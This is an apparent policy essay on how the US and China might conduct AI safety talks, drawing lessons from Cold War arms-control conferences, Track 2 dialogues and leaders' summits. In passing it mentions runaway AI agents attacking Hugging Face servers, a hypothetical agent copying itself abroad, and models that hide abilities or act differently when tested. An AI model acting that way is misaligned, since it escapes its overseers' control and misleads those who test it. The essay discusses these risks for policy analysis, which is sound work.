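The conference adjourned on December 18 without a date for resuming. Kuznetsov told reporters that the West had used it to gather military information, according to *Conference at Geneva* (1958), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Sobolev (1959) forwarded to the United Nations a Soviet proposal to resume on January 15, in *Question of Measures to Prevent Surprise Attack*. The Western governments did not accept the proposal, and the conference never met again.

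Foster still thought the talks were worthwhile. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials* records his list of what the Americans had gained, including some insight into Soviet military thinking. He now understood that Moscow valued secrecy as a military asset, since hiding a missile base protected it about as well as fortifying it. Foster also reported that Soviet experts had said a major surprise attack would require a build-up of ground forces, but General Alfred Gruenther, who was advising Dulles, suspected that Moscow's real policymakers believed otherwise. A government can choose its experts for their opinions, so even their sincere statements may reveal little about its policy.

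Foster also reported that the participants agreed it would be useless to resume on the "narrow technical-military basis" of their instructions. Kistiakowsky went further, telling Eisenhower, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, that inspection without arms limits could hurt the United States by revealing the location and readiness of its forces. He and his colleagues had come to think that inspection was worth pursuing only together with limits, as the working group had concluded in August.

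The Joint Chiefs were not persuaded. *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy* (Twining, 1959) conveyed their view that a new study should consider limits on the readiness of US forces only to prepare counterarguments. In July 1959 a British minister told Parliament that measures against surprise attack were now part of a wider Western plan for Europe, which the Soviet Union would have to discuss as a whole.

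Broader instructions would have given the delegates something to discuss but might not have produced an agreement. The Soviet government did not want foreigners inspecting its missile sites, and Washington could not have changed that by choosing different delegates.

### Geneva, 2024: extreme risks or export controls

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team.

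*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. The Chinese delegation also proposed joint research and development projects, according to *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024). The meeting produced no joint statement or decisions.

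Nobody has published a transcript, and the accounts differ on several points:

- **The subject.** Brookings describes a meeting about military uses of AI that drifted into politics and trade. In Singer's account the American subject was extreme risks, a category that also includes civilian accidents and misuse.
- **The preparation.** China-US Focus reported months of preparatory work. Ryan Hass, a former White House official for China, calls the meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared in the podcast Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).
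- **The result.** Both governments called the talks "constructive", as Xu and Yang (2024), in *Talks open window for cooperation*, reported for the state-run China Daily. Singer's verdict is that they failed to deliver meaningful progress.
- **The cause.** American writers mostly blame the choice of delegates or the lack of an agreed agenda. Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University told China Daily that US efforts to contain Chinese AI had made dialogue harder. Six days before the meeting, members of Congress had introduced a bill to restrict exports of AI systems.

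Some of these differences are easy to explain. Governments nearly always call a first meeting constructive, and officials can spend months arranging a meeting without settling its purpose. The contrast between technical Americans and diplomatic Chinese is probably overstated, since Chhabra is a lawyer, Center is a historian, and China's team included officials from its science and industry ministries. China also had a substantive reason to raise export controls, which affect its AI companies more directly than most safety measures would, so a Chinese delegation of engineers might well have raised them too.

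### Matching the delegations, and the dispute over the Treasury

Proposals from 2026 are meant to prevent a repeat. Brookings recommends that each government pair senior officials with technical experts from its main agencies, and that the US match the rank of China's delegates. Rumours at the time suggested that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. Someone that senior could approve follow-up work on the spot. But if the Americans had sent a team of evaluation specialists in response, the meeting would probably have turned political again.

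Senior officials can tell several ministries to cooperate after a session, and technical experts can notice when the two sides mean different things by "testing a model". The senior officials could open the session, leave the experts to compare methods, and return to decide what happens next.

The 1958 conference failed even though it already had this pairing. Kuznetsov was a senior diplomat accompanied by generals, and Foster brought scientists and officers. But the two delegations lacked an agreed subject. Hass stresses this kind of preparation, and wants officials to align their agendas and expectations before talks begin.

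However, the 1958 conference might never have opened if the governments had insisted on agreeing on an agenda first. They had exchanged notes for months and knew that they disagreed. Without the conference, Foster would have learned nothing about Soviet thinking. Before it opened, Minshull had suggested that the delegations need not agree on what an inspection system should cover, as long as each could discuss what interested it. For AI, a similar rule could give each side its own agenda items and bar either from making its answers depend on the other's.

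Export controls are the obvious issue for China to raise. Brookings wants to keep them out of the AI talks altogether, and Singer rejects any deal that trades chips for safety promises. Holding the AI and trade talks through the same channel makes it easy to link the two, but it also lets Chinese officials raise export controls in the trade session and keep them out of the AI session.

Bessent's role leading the American side was controversial before the talks began. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, argues that the Treasury is suited to tariffs and currencies but "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". In its view, Beijing limited the earlier talks by sending diplomats instead of engineers, and Washington was about to make the same mistake. R Street also worries that finance officials will negotiate binding commitments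 because they want a visible result from a summit.

The case for Bessent is mostly practical. He has access to the president and an established counterpart of suitable rank, Vice Premier He Lifeng. The Treasury also has its own stake, since Bessent has warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. A delegation led by the Commerce Department would bring more expertise, because Commerce houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main office for testing frontier models. But Commerce also administers the chip controls, so its delegation would face the same temptation to bargain.

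The binding deal R Street feared has not happened so far, as the September statements contained no limits on AI. Its complaint about expertise is better supported, because public accounts of the New York session name ministers but no technical staff. Specialists may also have attended, but neither government has said so.

### What companies know and what they want

Even a well-chosen government expert knows less about a new model than the company that built it. The company has the training records and internal test results, and it sees how the model behaves before anyone outside can use it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model to the public. Governments had to take a position on a danger that a private company had discovered and could describe best.

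Some of this knowledge helps show whether two countries face the same problem. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. A competitor's assessment is better evidence of a shared danger than two governments' statements of concern. Companies can also advise officials on what to keep secret. Singer wants Washington to work closely with developers so that American delegates do not accidentally reveal trade secrets or security information. He proposes that both sides discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts that make models reveal sensitive data.

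Companies in the delegations would be advising on rules that affect their own income. An American firm that sells access to closed models would benefit if the talks led to restrictions on open ones, which Chinese developers release and anyone can download. Chipmakers want to sell more chips to China. A developer could sincerely believe its own testing method is the best and still gain a great deal if two governments adopted it. Companies also make choices with diplomatic effects. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 150 organisations in 15 countries early help in defending against Mythos. The project included no Chinese institutions, and chief executive Dario Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

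Experts with a stake in the outcome have advised arms control delegations before. According to the magazine introduction to his *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter advised the American delegation in 1958 while working for RAND, a research corporation with Air Force contracts. Air Force bombers were among the weapons that an inspection system would have covered. The government owned those bombers and could check most of what RAND told it, but it has much less ability to check what an AI company says about an unreleased model.

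Companies could take part in at least three ways. As advisers, they would brief their own government before a session and answer its questions during breaks, without meeting the other delegation. This would protect secrets well, but the other side could never question the source of a claim. As witnesses, they would present evidence on a single agenda item, take questions from both delegations and leave before the officials discussed policy. They could also meet in a separate company track, where American and Chinese developers would compare test methods or security practices and report to both governments. Engineers could then talk directly, though lawyers on both sides would worry about export rules, competition law and leaks.

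For this dialogue, companies seem more useful as advisers and witnesses. Governments could call several competing companies, along with independent testers, so that no single developer defines the problem. Witnesses could rely on published test results, as the missile specialists relied on *Aviation Week*. A company track would make more sense once officials know which technical questions they want answered.

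Two governments can agree on a method for testing AI models without the developers, but the developers will have to use it. Leaving companies out entirely still appeals to diplomats. David Edelman of MIT told Hass that "intergovernmental" at the United Nations generally means that companies and civil society are not invited. He added that no state has a monopoly on AI the way governments do on nuclear weapons.

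### What unofficial talks can do

Experts in Track 2 meetings have more time and freedom than officials. Edelman, who used to work in government, says officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and hope others will do that work. Governments also have "total deniability" because they can adopt or ignore an idea from such a meeting without committing themselves to anything. China-US Focus adds that past expert exchanges on military AI clarified terms and simulated possible crises. An official who took part in such a simulation might reveal real plans.

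The best-known Cold War example is Pugwash, a series of conferences on nuclear weapons. It is named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists from both blocs and elsewhere first met in July 1957. They attended as individuals, although the Soviet participants needed their government's approval to travel. The conferences and their co-founder Joseph Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, but the prize is poor evidence that the conferences changed policy.

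There is better evidence that one proposal from unofficial talks reached a national leader. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London suggested using sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests, so that fewer foreign inspectors would have to enter either country. That December, Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy offering three such stations on Soviet territory. But the two governments still disagreed about inspections, so the 1963 test ban left out underground tests.

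Pugwash participants also claim some credit for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American scientists had argued to Soviet colleagues since the early 1960s that such defences would lead each side to build more missiles. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected the argument when he met President Lyndon Johnson in June 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later. The scientists may have helped to change minds in Moscow, but the Soviet government also had reason to fear an expensive race against better American technology, and the two influences are hard to separate.

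People also carried ideas between unofficial meetings and government. Wiesner, who had served on the 1958 delegation, attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser weeks later.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a deliberate attempt to do something similar for AI. Leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, first met in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, two months before the official Geneva talks, participants proposed red lines for AI systems. For example, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction.

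There is little evidence that IDAIS has changed policy. In September 2026 Bessent named out-of-control AI agents as a shared risk, which is close to the scientists' first concern, but runaway agents had just attacked Hugging Face, and that is enough to explain his interest. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi was about human control of nuclear weapons, which the Beijing red lines do not cover. The statement is closer to the work of a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run for seven years, but Hass and Edelman, who both take part in that dialogue, did not claim credit for the statement in their podcast.

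The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2024), which reports on another unofficial dialogue, urged both governments to put technical experts on their delegations. It also suggested that China consider an AI safety institute and that official negotiators consider relaxing chip controls for civilian use. Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes four months later, in February 2025, though the idea was already in circulation. The US tightened its chip controls soon after the recommendations, cleared some Nvidia chips for sale to China in 2025, and added new restrictions in November 2026. The dialogue's Chinese delegation included an executive from a semiconductor materials company, but neither side listed anyone from a frontier AI developer.

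## Exploratory talks: how governments map a shared problem

Ideas from unofficial meetings affect policy only when officials take them up, and exploratory talks let officials do that without promising anything. Governments rarely describe the format as a procedure, but it has five steps:

1. Each capital gives its delegation a mandate that allows discussion and rules out commitments.
2. Each side explains how it sees the danger: what could go wrong, who might cause it and how soon.
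3. The delegations compare their terms and measurements, so that both mean the same thing by "test" or "incident".
4. They list the problems that might suit a negotiation, and set aside those that each country can handle alone or that neither wants to discuss.
5. The capitals decide whether to negotiate, continue exploring or stop.

The last step is the easiest to skip, since scheduling another meeting offends nobody.

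### Five weeks in Helsinki, 1969

The United States and the Soviet Union took all five steps in the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), held in Helsinki from November 17 to December 22, 1969. Earlier that year, Secretary of State William Rogers had suggested "a couple of weeks of preliminary talks" in Moscow or Washington, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Shortly before the talks opened, Time's *What Can SALT Halt?* reported that the first round would mostly set an agenda.

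President Richard Nixon's opening message, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, offered "bona fide negotiations on concrete issues". The delegation's private instructions were more cautious. The State Department's guidance cable, *Strategic Considerations*, told the delegates to explain American strategic thinking as a basis for later discussions, and to learn as much as possible about Soviet planning and how seriously Moscow took arms control. They could not commit the United States to a proposal, or appear to, and could use only figures from unclassified official documents. Above all, they had to avoid seeming to be on "an intelligence fishing expedition", which must have been difficult while they were trying to learn about Soviet planning.

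The cable's talking points included a theory of how the arms race worked. Weapons took years to develop, so each government had to decide what to build before it knew what the other would have. Each built extra weapons as insurance, and the other side responded to them. If the theory was right, better information could slow the competition, and the State Department thought the two sides could share some information without giving up military secrets.

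The cable also proposed two meanings for "stability": in a crisis, neither side would gain by striking first, and over the longer run, neither would feel forced to start a major new weapons programme. The delegates were to ask for Soviet views on total throw weight, roughly the load that all of a country's missiles could carry, as a possible measurement.

Soviet and American negotiators could not agree on the most basic term, "strategic". The Soviets wanted it to cover any weapon that could reach the other country's territory. That definition included American aircraft in Europe and on carriers, but not Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. The Americans wanted to discuss only weapons of intercontinental range. Each definition left out weapons that its own side wanted to keep, and the dispute continued after the 1972 agreements.

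Tal's *SALT Begins* reports that the chief delegates, Gerard Smith and Vladimir Semenov, agreed at their first meeting to keep the sessions classified and give no press briefings. Smith had to clear his statements with Washington. In public the two sides were friendly, and Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* (1969) describes how their ambassadors sent out joint invitations to a cocktail party in Russian and English.

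Russian Life (2007) summarises the result as a better understanding of each side's views and of the range of questions to consider. Importantly, the Americans found the Soviet delegates more interested than expected in limiting missile defences, two years after Premier Kosygin had rejected the idea. The delegations also drew up a list of subjects for the main talks, which opened in Vienna the following April. Nixon then widened Smith's instructions, authorising him to approach the issues "in the most comprehensive manner" (Nixon, in *Message to Ambassador Gerard C. Smith*).

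Talks on AI are unlikely to move as quickly. The American and Soviet governments had been preparing for SALT since before August 1968, when the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia led President Johnson to call off the planned opening. They could also count each other's missile silos from space. American and Chinese officials have no comparable way to observe each other's AI models, so they would spend more time establishing basic facts.

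### Baskets for Europe, 1972–73

Before the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, more than thirty governments had to sort through a long list of subjects. They held preparatory talks from November 22, 1972, to June 8, 1973, at Dipoli, a student union building in Espoo, just outside Helsinki. The Soviet government mainly wanted other countries to accept Europe's post-war borders, but also wanted trade. Western governments wanted people and information to move more freely between East and West.

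Switzerland suggested sorting the proposals into groups, which the delegates called baskets:

- Basket I covered security, including borders and advance notice of military manoeuvres.
- Basket II covered trade, science, technology and the environment.
- Basket III covered human contacts, information, culture and education.
- Basket IV covered what should happen after the conference.

The delegates wrote instructions for the committees that would negotiate each basket, and agreed that any one government could block a decision by objecting. They left troop cuts to the separate talks in Vienna.

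Even with the sorting, the conference ran long. Washington and Moscow had expected it to open at the end of June 1973 and finish by September, but the leaders did not sign its Final Act until August 1, 1975. Basket III was especially hard. In the Office of the Historian's published collection of American diplomatic documents, the chapter on Basket III covers eight months of 1974 and contains 64 documents, more than any other chapter.

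But the baskets let specialists work separately and gave each side something to trade. Moscow disliked the commitments on human contacts but accepted them because it wanted the text on borders. A broad agenda helped governments that intended to bargain. When governments only want to compare what they know, it can lead each side to hold back on one subject until it gets its way on another.

### AI alone, or biotechnology, quantum technology and cyber operations too

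A forum on "emerging technology" could have one basket per technology. Biotechnology has the strongest case for inclusion, since AI could help people make biological weapons. But much of biosecurity has little to do with AI. Laboratory safety and checks on synthetic DNA orders involve health ministries and biotechnology companies. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covers biological weapons.

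Cyber operations overlap with AI even more, but both governments carry them out, often against each other, so an open-ended discussion would quickly turn to accusations of spying. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) proposes the narrower tasks of identifying types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and drawing up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled attacks. Officials could also limit the talks to cybercrime, which both governments want to stop.

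Quantum technology is the least suitable topic for exploratory talks. The main danger is that a powerful quantum computer could break widely used encryption, and each country can reduce that danger by changing its own encryption. Joint talks would add little and would bring in another dispute over export controls.

Xiao suggests sorting by type of danger instead, using three groups from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and children. These groups seem to suit AI better. Biological and cyber misuse both fit in the first, and quantum technology is excluded unless AI changes the danger. She expects misuse to offer the clearest chance of early cooperation, and systemic risks to be the least politically sensitive.

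Military AI fits none of the three groups well. Camp and Bachman (2025) propose a separate official dialogue on it in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The dialogue would build on the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons. A separate dialogue makes sense because officials at a Treasury-led meeting cannot say much about how armed forces use AI. It would also allow civilian talks to continue if the military ones stalled.

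The best agenda for now would therefore cover AI, and include biology and cyber only where AI makes a difference. It could expand later. According to ChinaTechNews.com, Bessent said in November that the need to manage new areas of risk would grow as the technology advanced.

### The case for talks without bargaining

In a July 2026 commentary for Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue that the US-China dialogue should consist of "parallel" discussions and actions rather than negotiation, an idea they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Each side would explain what it does about a danger and then act as it thinks best. Neither would make its own testing or restraint depend on a concession from the other.

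One proposal for these talks is a short list of dangers that specialists can treat as technical problems: AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could seriously damage critical infrastructure. Officials would compare how they test models before release and reduce the dangers they find. Besides chip controls, the talks would exclude pressure on Chinese open models and Chinese access to American models, though they could include work on making open models safer.

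They cite the 2024 nuclear statement as their precedent. In their reading, Biden and Xi each already wanted humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so US and Chinese officials negotiated only when and how to say so.

Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, would start with testing methods. He compares them to crash tests for cars, except that an AI model changes after its release as developers update it and users find new abilities. Sheehan named more specific topics at a Brookings event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), including tests for loss of control, models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and sandboxes, which are closed environments for trying out risky systems. At the same event, Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended "selective sharing", in which the two sides could begin with limited, even public,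 information about incidents and add to it later.

Parallel action may suit Beijing because neither government has to adopt the other's framework. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants mutual exchange on test methods but says China would not accept a place in risk frameworks that the United States alone defines, aisafetychina reported.

Some American experts want more than exploratory talks. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines and a way to manage crises. At the Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, disagreed with the arms-control approach. He pointed out that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations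 need.

The 2024 statement is a convenient precedent because neither side gave up much by making the promise. In the earlier example based on Schelling's work, a government that practised restraint lost 5 units and got only 2 back, so it needed the others to do the same. Parallel action works for measures that benefit a country even if it acts alone, such as a better safety test that takes 1 unit and returns 2 to the country that uses it. Each government should take those measures anyway, and talks help by spreading good methods faster. But parallel action can't produce a limit that makes sense only if the other side accepts it too.

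MacCarthy and Schonander seem to accept this, since they allow that red lines and limits on releases might come later, once the two sides trust each other more. McGuire's goals are probably out of reach in a first round, but a dialogue that permanently excludes bargaining would never address the hardest part of the problem.

### One agenda item: tests for help with biological weapons

Suppose the two delegations want to compare how they test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. In a common design, researchers recruit two groups of people with similar training. Both groups may use the internet, but only one may also use the model. Graders then score each person's work without knowing which group that person was in, and the difference between the groups' scores is the model's "uplift".

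Singer argues that neither side should share the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology, where it could increase the danger. The two sides can use the same reasoning to decide which other parts of the test to share.

| Part of the test | Can be shared | Must be withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | The type of person the test represents, such as a novice or a trained biologist | Intelligence about real groups |
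| Tasks | Harmless practice tasks | The real questions, good answers and grading keys |
| Method | Group sizes, time limits, rules for graders | Prompts that get around a model's safeguards |
| Result | Whether the model passed an agreed threshold | Which steps the model helped with most |
| Safeguards | How testers check that filters work | Known gaps in the filters |

The result needs the most care because a breakdown by step would show a potential attacker exactly where to ask the model for help, while an overall grade would reveal very little.

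Even the harmless parts of these tests are worth comparing. Suppose each group has 40 people, and 4 succeed without the model and 10 with it. One government might report the rise from 10% to 25% as a gain of 15 percentage points, and the other as a 2.5-fold increase, which sounds much worse. The sample is also too small to settle whether the model helps, because the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −1 to +31 points. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, it would run from about 7 to 23. Two honest laboratories could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. They could prevent this by agreeing on group sizes and on how to report a gain, without revealing any biological facts.

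OpenAI ran a similar test in early 2024 with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students. It measured small gains that were not statistically significant. The test used a version of GPT-4, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

The delegations could also check whether their secret tests give the same results. Many Chinese models are free to download, so an American and a Chinese laboratory could each test the same older model in private and exchange only the final grade. If the grades differed, the experts would know that their methods needed improvement. If Beijing objected to using a Chinese model, the laboratories could use an open American one instead.

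Each side would still have to trust the results the other reports, which is acceptable in exploratory talks because nobody gives anything up in return. A government that agreed to hold back a model because of such a test would want much better evidence.

### How exploratory talks go wrong

Governments can use talks as a substitute for action, pointing to them as proof that they take a danger seriously while the danger grows. The United States continued to test missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads during the SALT round in Helsinki, and deployed the first of them in June 1970, while negotiators were meeting in Vienna. The Soviet Union deployed its own a few years later. The talks neither caused nor prevented these deployments.

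AI capabilities change faster than missile capabilities did. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by China Daily, the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 9% on benchmark scores in May 2026, when the governments agreed to talk, and by about 3% in early October. An assessment made in May of which country had which dangerous capabilities would have been out of date by October. Sheehan's first hope for the November round was a "structured ongoing dialogue", which would help keep officials in contact but doesn't specify what they should finish. A mandate could set a date for deciding whether to negotiate, continue exploratory talks or stop, and require one product from each session, such as an agreed definition.

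Leaks are hard to prevent, even with a rule about secrets. Two days after the Helsinki talks opened, the CIA (1969) informed Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that Smith had called the whole American delegation together to warn of security hazards and had set up a system for reporting every contact with the Soviets. Questions can reveal secrets too. If American experts ask how to catch a model that hides its abilities during tests, their Chinese counterparts may conclude that American methods don't work well. Using written questions cleared in advance would reduce this risk but make the conversation stiffer.

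Apparent agreement on a phrase can hide a disagreement. Both governments worry about AI getting out of control, but "loss of control" has at least three plausible meanings:

| Event | Operators cannot stop the system | The system breaks its limits | The government cannot control who uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A test agent attacks another company's servers before its developer shuts it down | No | Yes | No |
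| An agent copies itself to computers abroad and keeps running | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| A developer releases a model openly and users remove its safeguards | No | No | Yes |

Under the third meaning, much of China's AI industry would count as lost control, so Beijing could hardly accept it. The first would leave out accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which, according to Xiao, people contained with the help of an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Translation is also a problem, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American may think a proposal is only about accidents when a Chinese speaker also means protection against foreign threats.

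Before the November round, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, put definitions first among the possible topics. It argued that the two sides could not coordinate without agreeing on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control. Officials from each side could start by separately sorting a dozen invented incidents, then discuss only those on which they differed. This would expose a misunderstanding faster than drafting a definition would.

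Exploratory talks also end easily when relations worsen, because neither side loses a concrete benefit by leaving. American and Chinese officials met in Washington on November 6, 2023, for their first talks on nuclear arms control in years. Mallory Stewart of the State Department and Sun Xiaobo of the Chinese Foreign Ministry led the delegations. American officials later complained that China had not responded substantively to their proposals for reducing risks. On July 17, 2024, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that it had suspended discussions on another round, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan.

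The arms sales may not have been the only reason. China had about 500 nuclear warheads at the time and the United States had roughly 3,700 in its stockpile, so Beijing had little to gain from openness about a smaller force that it was still expanding. If it already doubted that the talks were worthwhile, the arms sales gave it an opportunity to stop. AI is different because the two countries are much closer to equal, and China has dangers of its own to learn about.

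Some contact on nuclear matters continued after the suspension. Biden and Xi made their statement on AI and nuclear weapons only four months later. The lesson for AI is perhaps to keep more than one channel open, so that experts can keep talking when officials stop.

Xiao recommends that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a session. The leaders met in Shenzhen even though Washington had tightened chip controls just before the summit, but exploratory talks depend on sessions between technical experts, which are easier to cancel than a leaders' meeting.

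## Summits: what leaders' meetings can and cannot settle

Leaders' meetings are hard to cancel because a leader who pulls out has to explain why in public. Once two leaders fix a date, officials who have argued for months must agree by then or admit that there is nothing to sign. Nixon arrived in Moscow on May 22, 1972, to sign the first SALT agreements with Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, and the negotiators settled the last details only on May 26, hours before the ceremony.

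Leaders can also overrule their ministries. Bessent had spoken openly of differences between Treasury and Commerce over AI chips. AsiaOne reported that after the Shenzhen summit he played them down and said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions. While two departments disagree, a Chinese vice premier can't rely on what either says about chips, but at a summit Xi can ask Trump directly, since Trump makes the decision.

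Every ministry answers to the leader, so a leader can combine issues from different ministries in one deal, for example by trading farm purchases for tariff cuts. Leaders can also order officials to start work. The AI dialogue that the two governments confirmed in September exists because Trump and Xi wanted it.

These powers have drawbacks. Negotiators facing a deadline are tempted to cover a disagreement with a vague phrase. Leaders also dislike going home without a result, so they favour subjects on which they can succeed. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that both sides might want to start with something relatively easy, and that farm trade was easier than AI or export controls.

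An understanding between two leaders may not outlast their time in office. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge ...", but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### Geneva, Glassboro and Reykjavik

At three Cold War summits, American and Soviet leaders discussed arms proposals without agreeing on them. Parts of all three proposals later became treaties, though some of the summits contributed much more to this than others.

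| | Geneva, July 1955 | Glassboro, June 1967 | Reykjavik, October 1986 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | Months, but the main American proposal came as a surprise | A few days | Eleven days from the announcement, after 19 months of arms talks |
| Proposal | "Open Skies": exchange military blueprints and allow aerial photography | Limit missile defences | Halve long-range nuclear forces and remove medium-range missiles from Europe |
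| Immediate result | No agreement; foreign ministers continue the talks | No agreement, and no date for arms talks | Breakdown over research on missile defence |
| Later effect | Treaty on Open Skies, 1992 | SALT from 1969, missile defence treaty in 1972 | Treaties of 1987 and 1991 |

The Open Skies idea came from a panel of experts that Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to President Eisenhower, had assembled a month before the Geneva conference. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was sceptical, and Eisenhower made his final decision at the conference. Soviet Premier Nikolai Bulganin responded that the proposal might have merit. Over drinks afterwards, Khrushchev told Eisenhower that he disagreed with the premier and that the plan was a way to spy on the Soviet Union. Eisenhower drew the useful conclusion that Khrushchev was in charge.

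The leaders passed the subject to their foreign ministers, who met that autumn and agreed on nothing. The United States then photographed Soviet territory without permission, first from U-2 aircraft and later from satellites. The Soviets shot down one U-2 shortly before the failed Paris summit of 1960. The 1992 treaty used Eisenhower's name for the idea, Open Skies, but the Soviet Union no longer existed by then, so the summit deserves little of the credit.

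The Glassboro summit was improvised. Premier Kosygin had come to New York for a United Nations session on the war in the Middle East, and President Johnson did not want to go there, so they met at a college in New Jersey, about halfway between New York and Washington. Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that missile defences would make each side build more missiles. Kosygin thought it absurd to object to weapons that protect people.

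Kosygin probably could not have agreed even if they had persuaded him, because he shared power with Brezhnev and the rest of the Soviet leadership. A summit can commit a country on the spot only if someone with the authority to make the decision attends. Three months after the meeting, McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited missile defence of its own. In the summer of 1968, the two governments agreed to hold arms talks, after their officials had worked on the question for a year.

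Reykjavik came closest to a large agreement. The Americans expected a short meeting to prepare a later summit in Washington, but Mikhail Gorbachev brought a complete package of proposals. Experts led by the American negotiator Paul Nitze and the Soviet marshal Sergei Akhromeyev worked through the night and agreed on ceilings of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads for each side. The next afternoon Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev talked about abolishing all nuclear weapons. They failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on Reagan's space-based missile defence to laboratories for ten years, and Reagan refused.

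Gorbachev had tied every part of the package to that condition, so the leaders also lost the parts they had agreed on. In February 1987 he separated medium-range missiles from the package, and that December the two leaders signed a treaty banning those missiles. Their countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty. The 1991 treaty on long-range weapons used the same ceilings, 1,600 and 6,000, that the experts had worked out overnight in Reykjavik. Linking issues at a summit can therefore hold up an agreement that is nearly ready.

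The leaders' boldest idea, abolishing nuclear weapons, came to nothing, but it alarmed people who had not been at the meeting. Reagan had not consulted the NATO allies or his own Joint Chiefs about it, and British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher flew to Camp David a month later for reassurance.

The 1986 Reykjavik summit shows how much negotiators can achieve in a weekend when officials have already done the groundwork. Nitze and Akhromeyev could agree on numbers overnight because both sides had counted missiles and warheads for years, but AI has no comparable unit to count.

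### What Biden and Xi agreed in 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, during the APEC summit. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said, less specifically, that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly, with attention to its risks.

The United States had already adopted the first principle in its 2022 nuclear policy, and Britain and France had adopted it too. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. Washington therefore mainly wanted China to make it in public.

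The statement does not cover most of the ways AI could affect a nuclear decision. For example, a president could approve a launch because an AI warning system reported incoming missiles and recommended launching within eight minutes. A human would have made that decision, even if the report was a false alarm. The statement sets no rules for warning systems, target selection or how much time a person must have to decide. It also does not define "human control" or provide any means of verification. Verification would require access to some of the most secret software in either country.

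But the two governments published the same commitment in nearly the same words, so later officials can hold each other to it. The 2026 summit in Shenzhen produced less than this on AI.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on November 19, 2026, but AI was not the main subject. The day before, American officials had told CNBC that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026).

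Several claims about AI came out of the meeting, from different people:

| Claim | Where it comes from | In the official Chinese accounts? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI must always remain under human control | Xi, in the meeting | Yes |
| The two countries should cooperate more on "super intelligence" | Trump, in the meeting | Yes, in the Chinese-language version |
| Humans should be involved in major military decisions | Bessent, on CNBC | No |
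| It is good to have "minimum guardrails" | Trump, on NBC | No |

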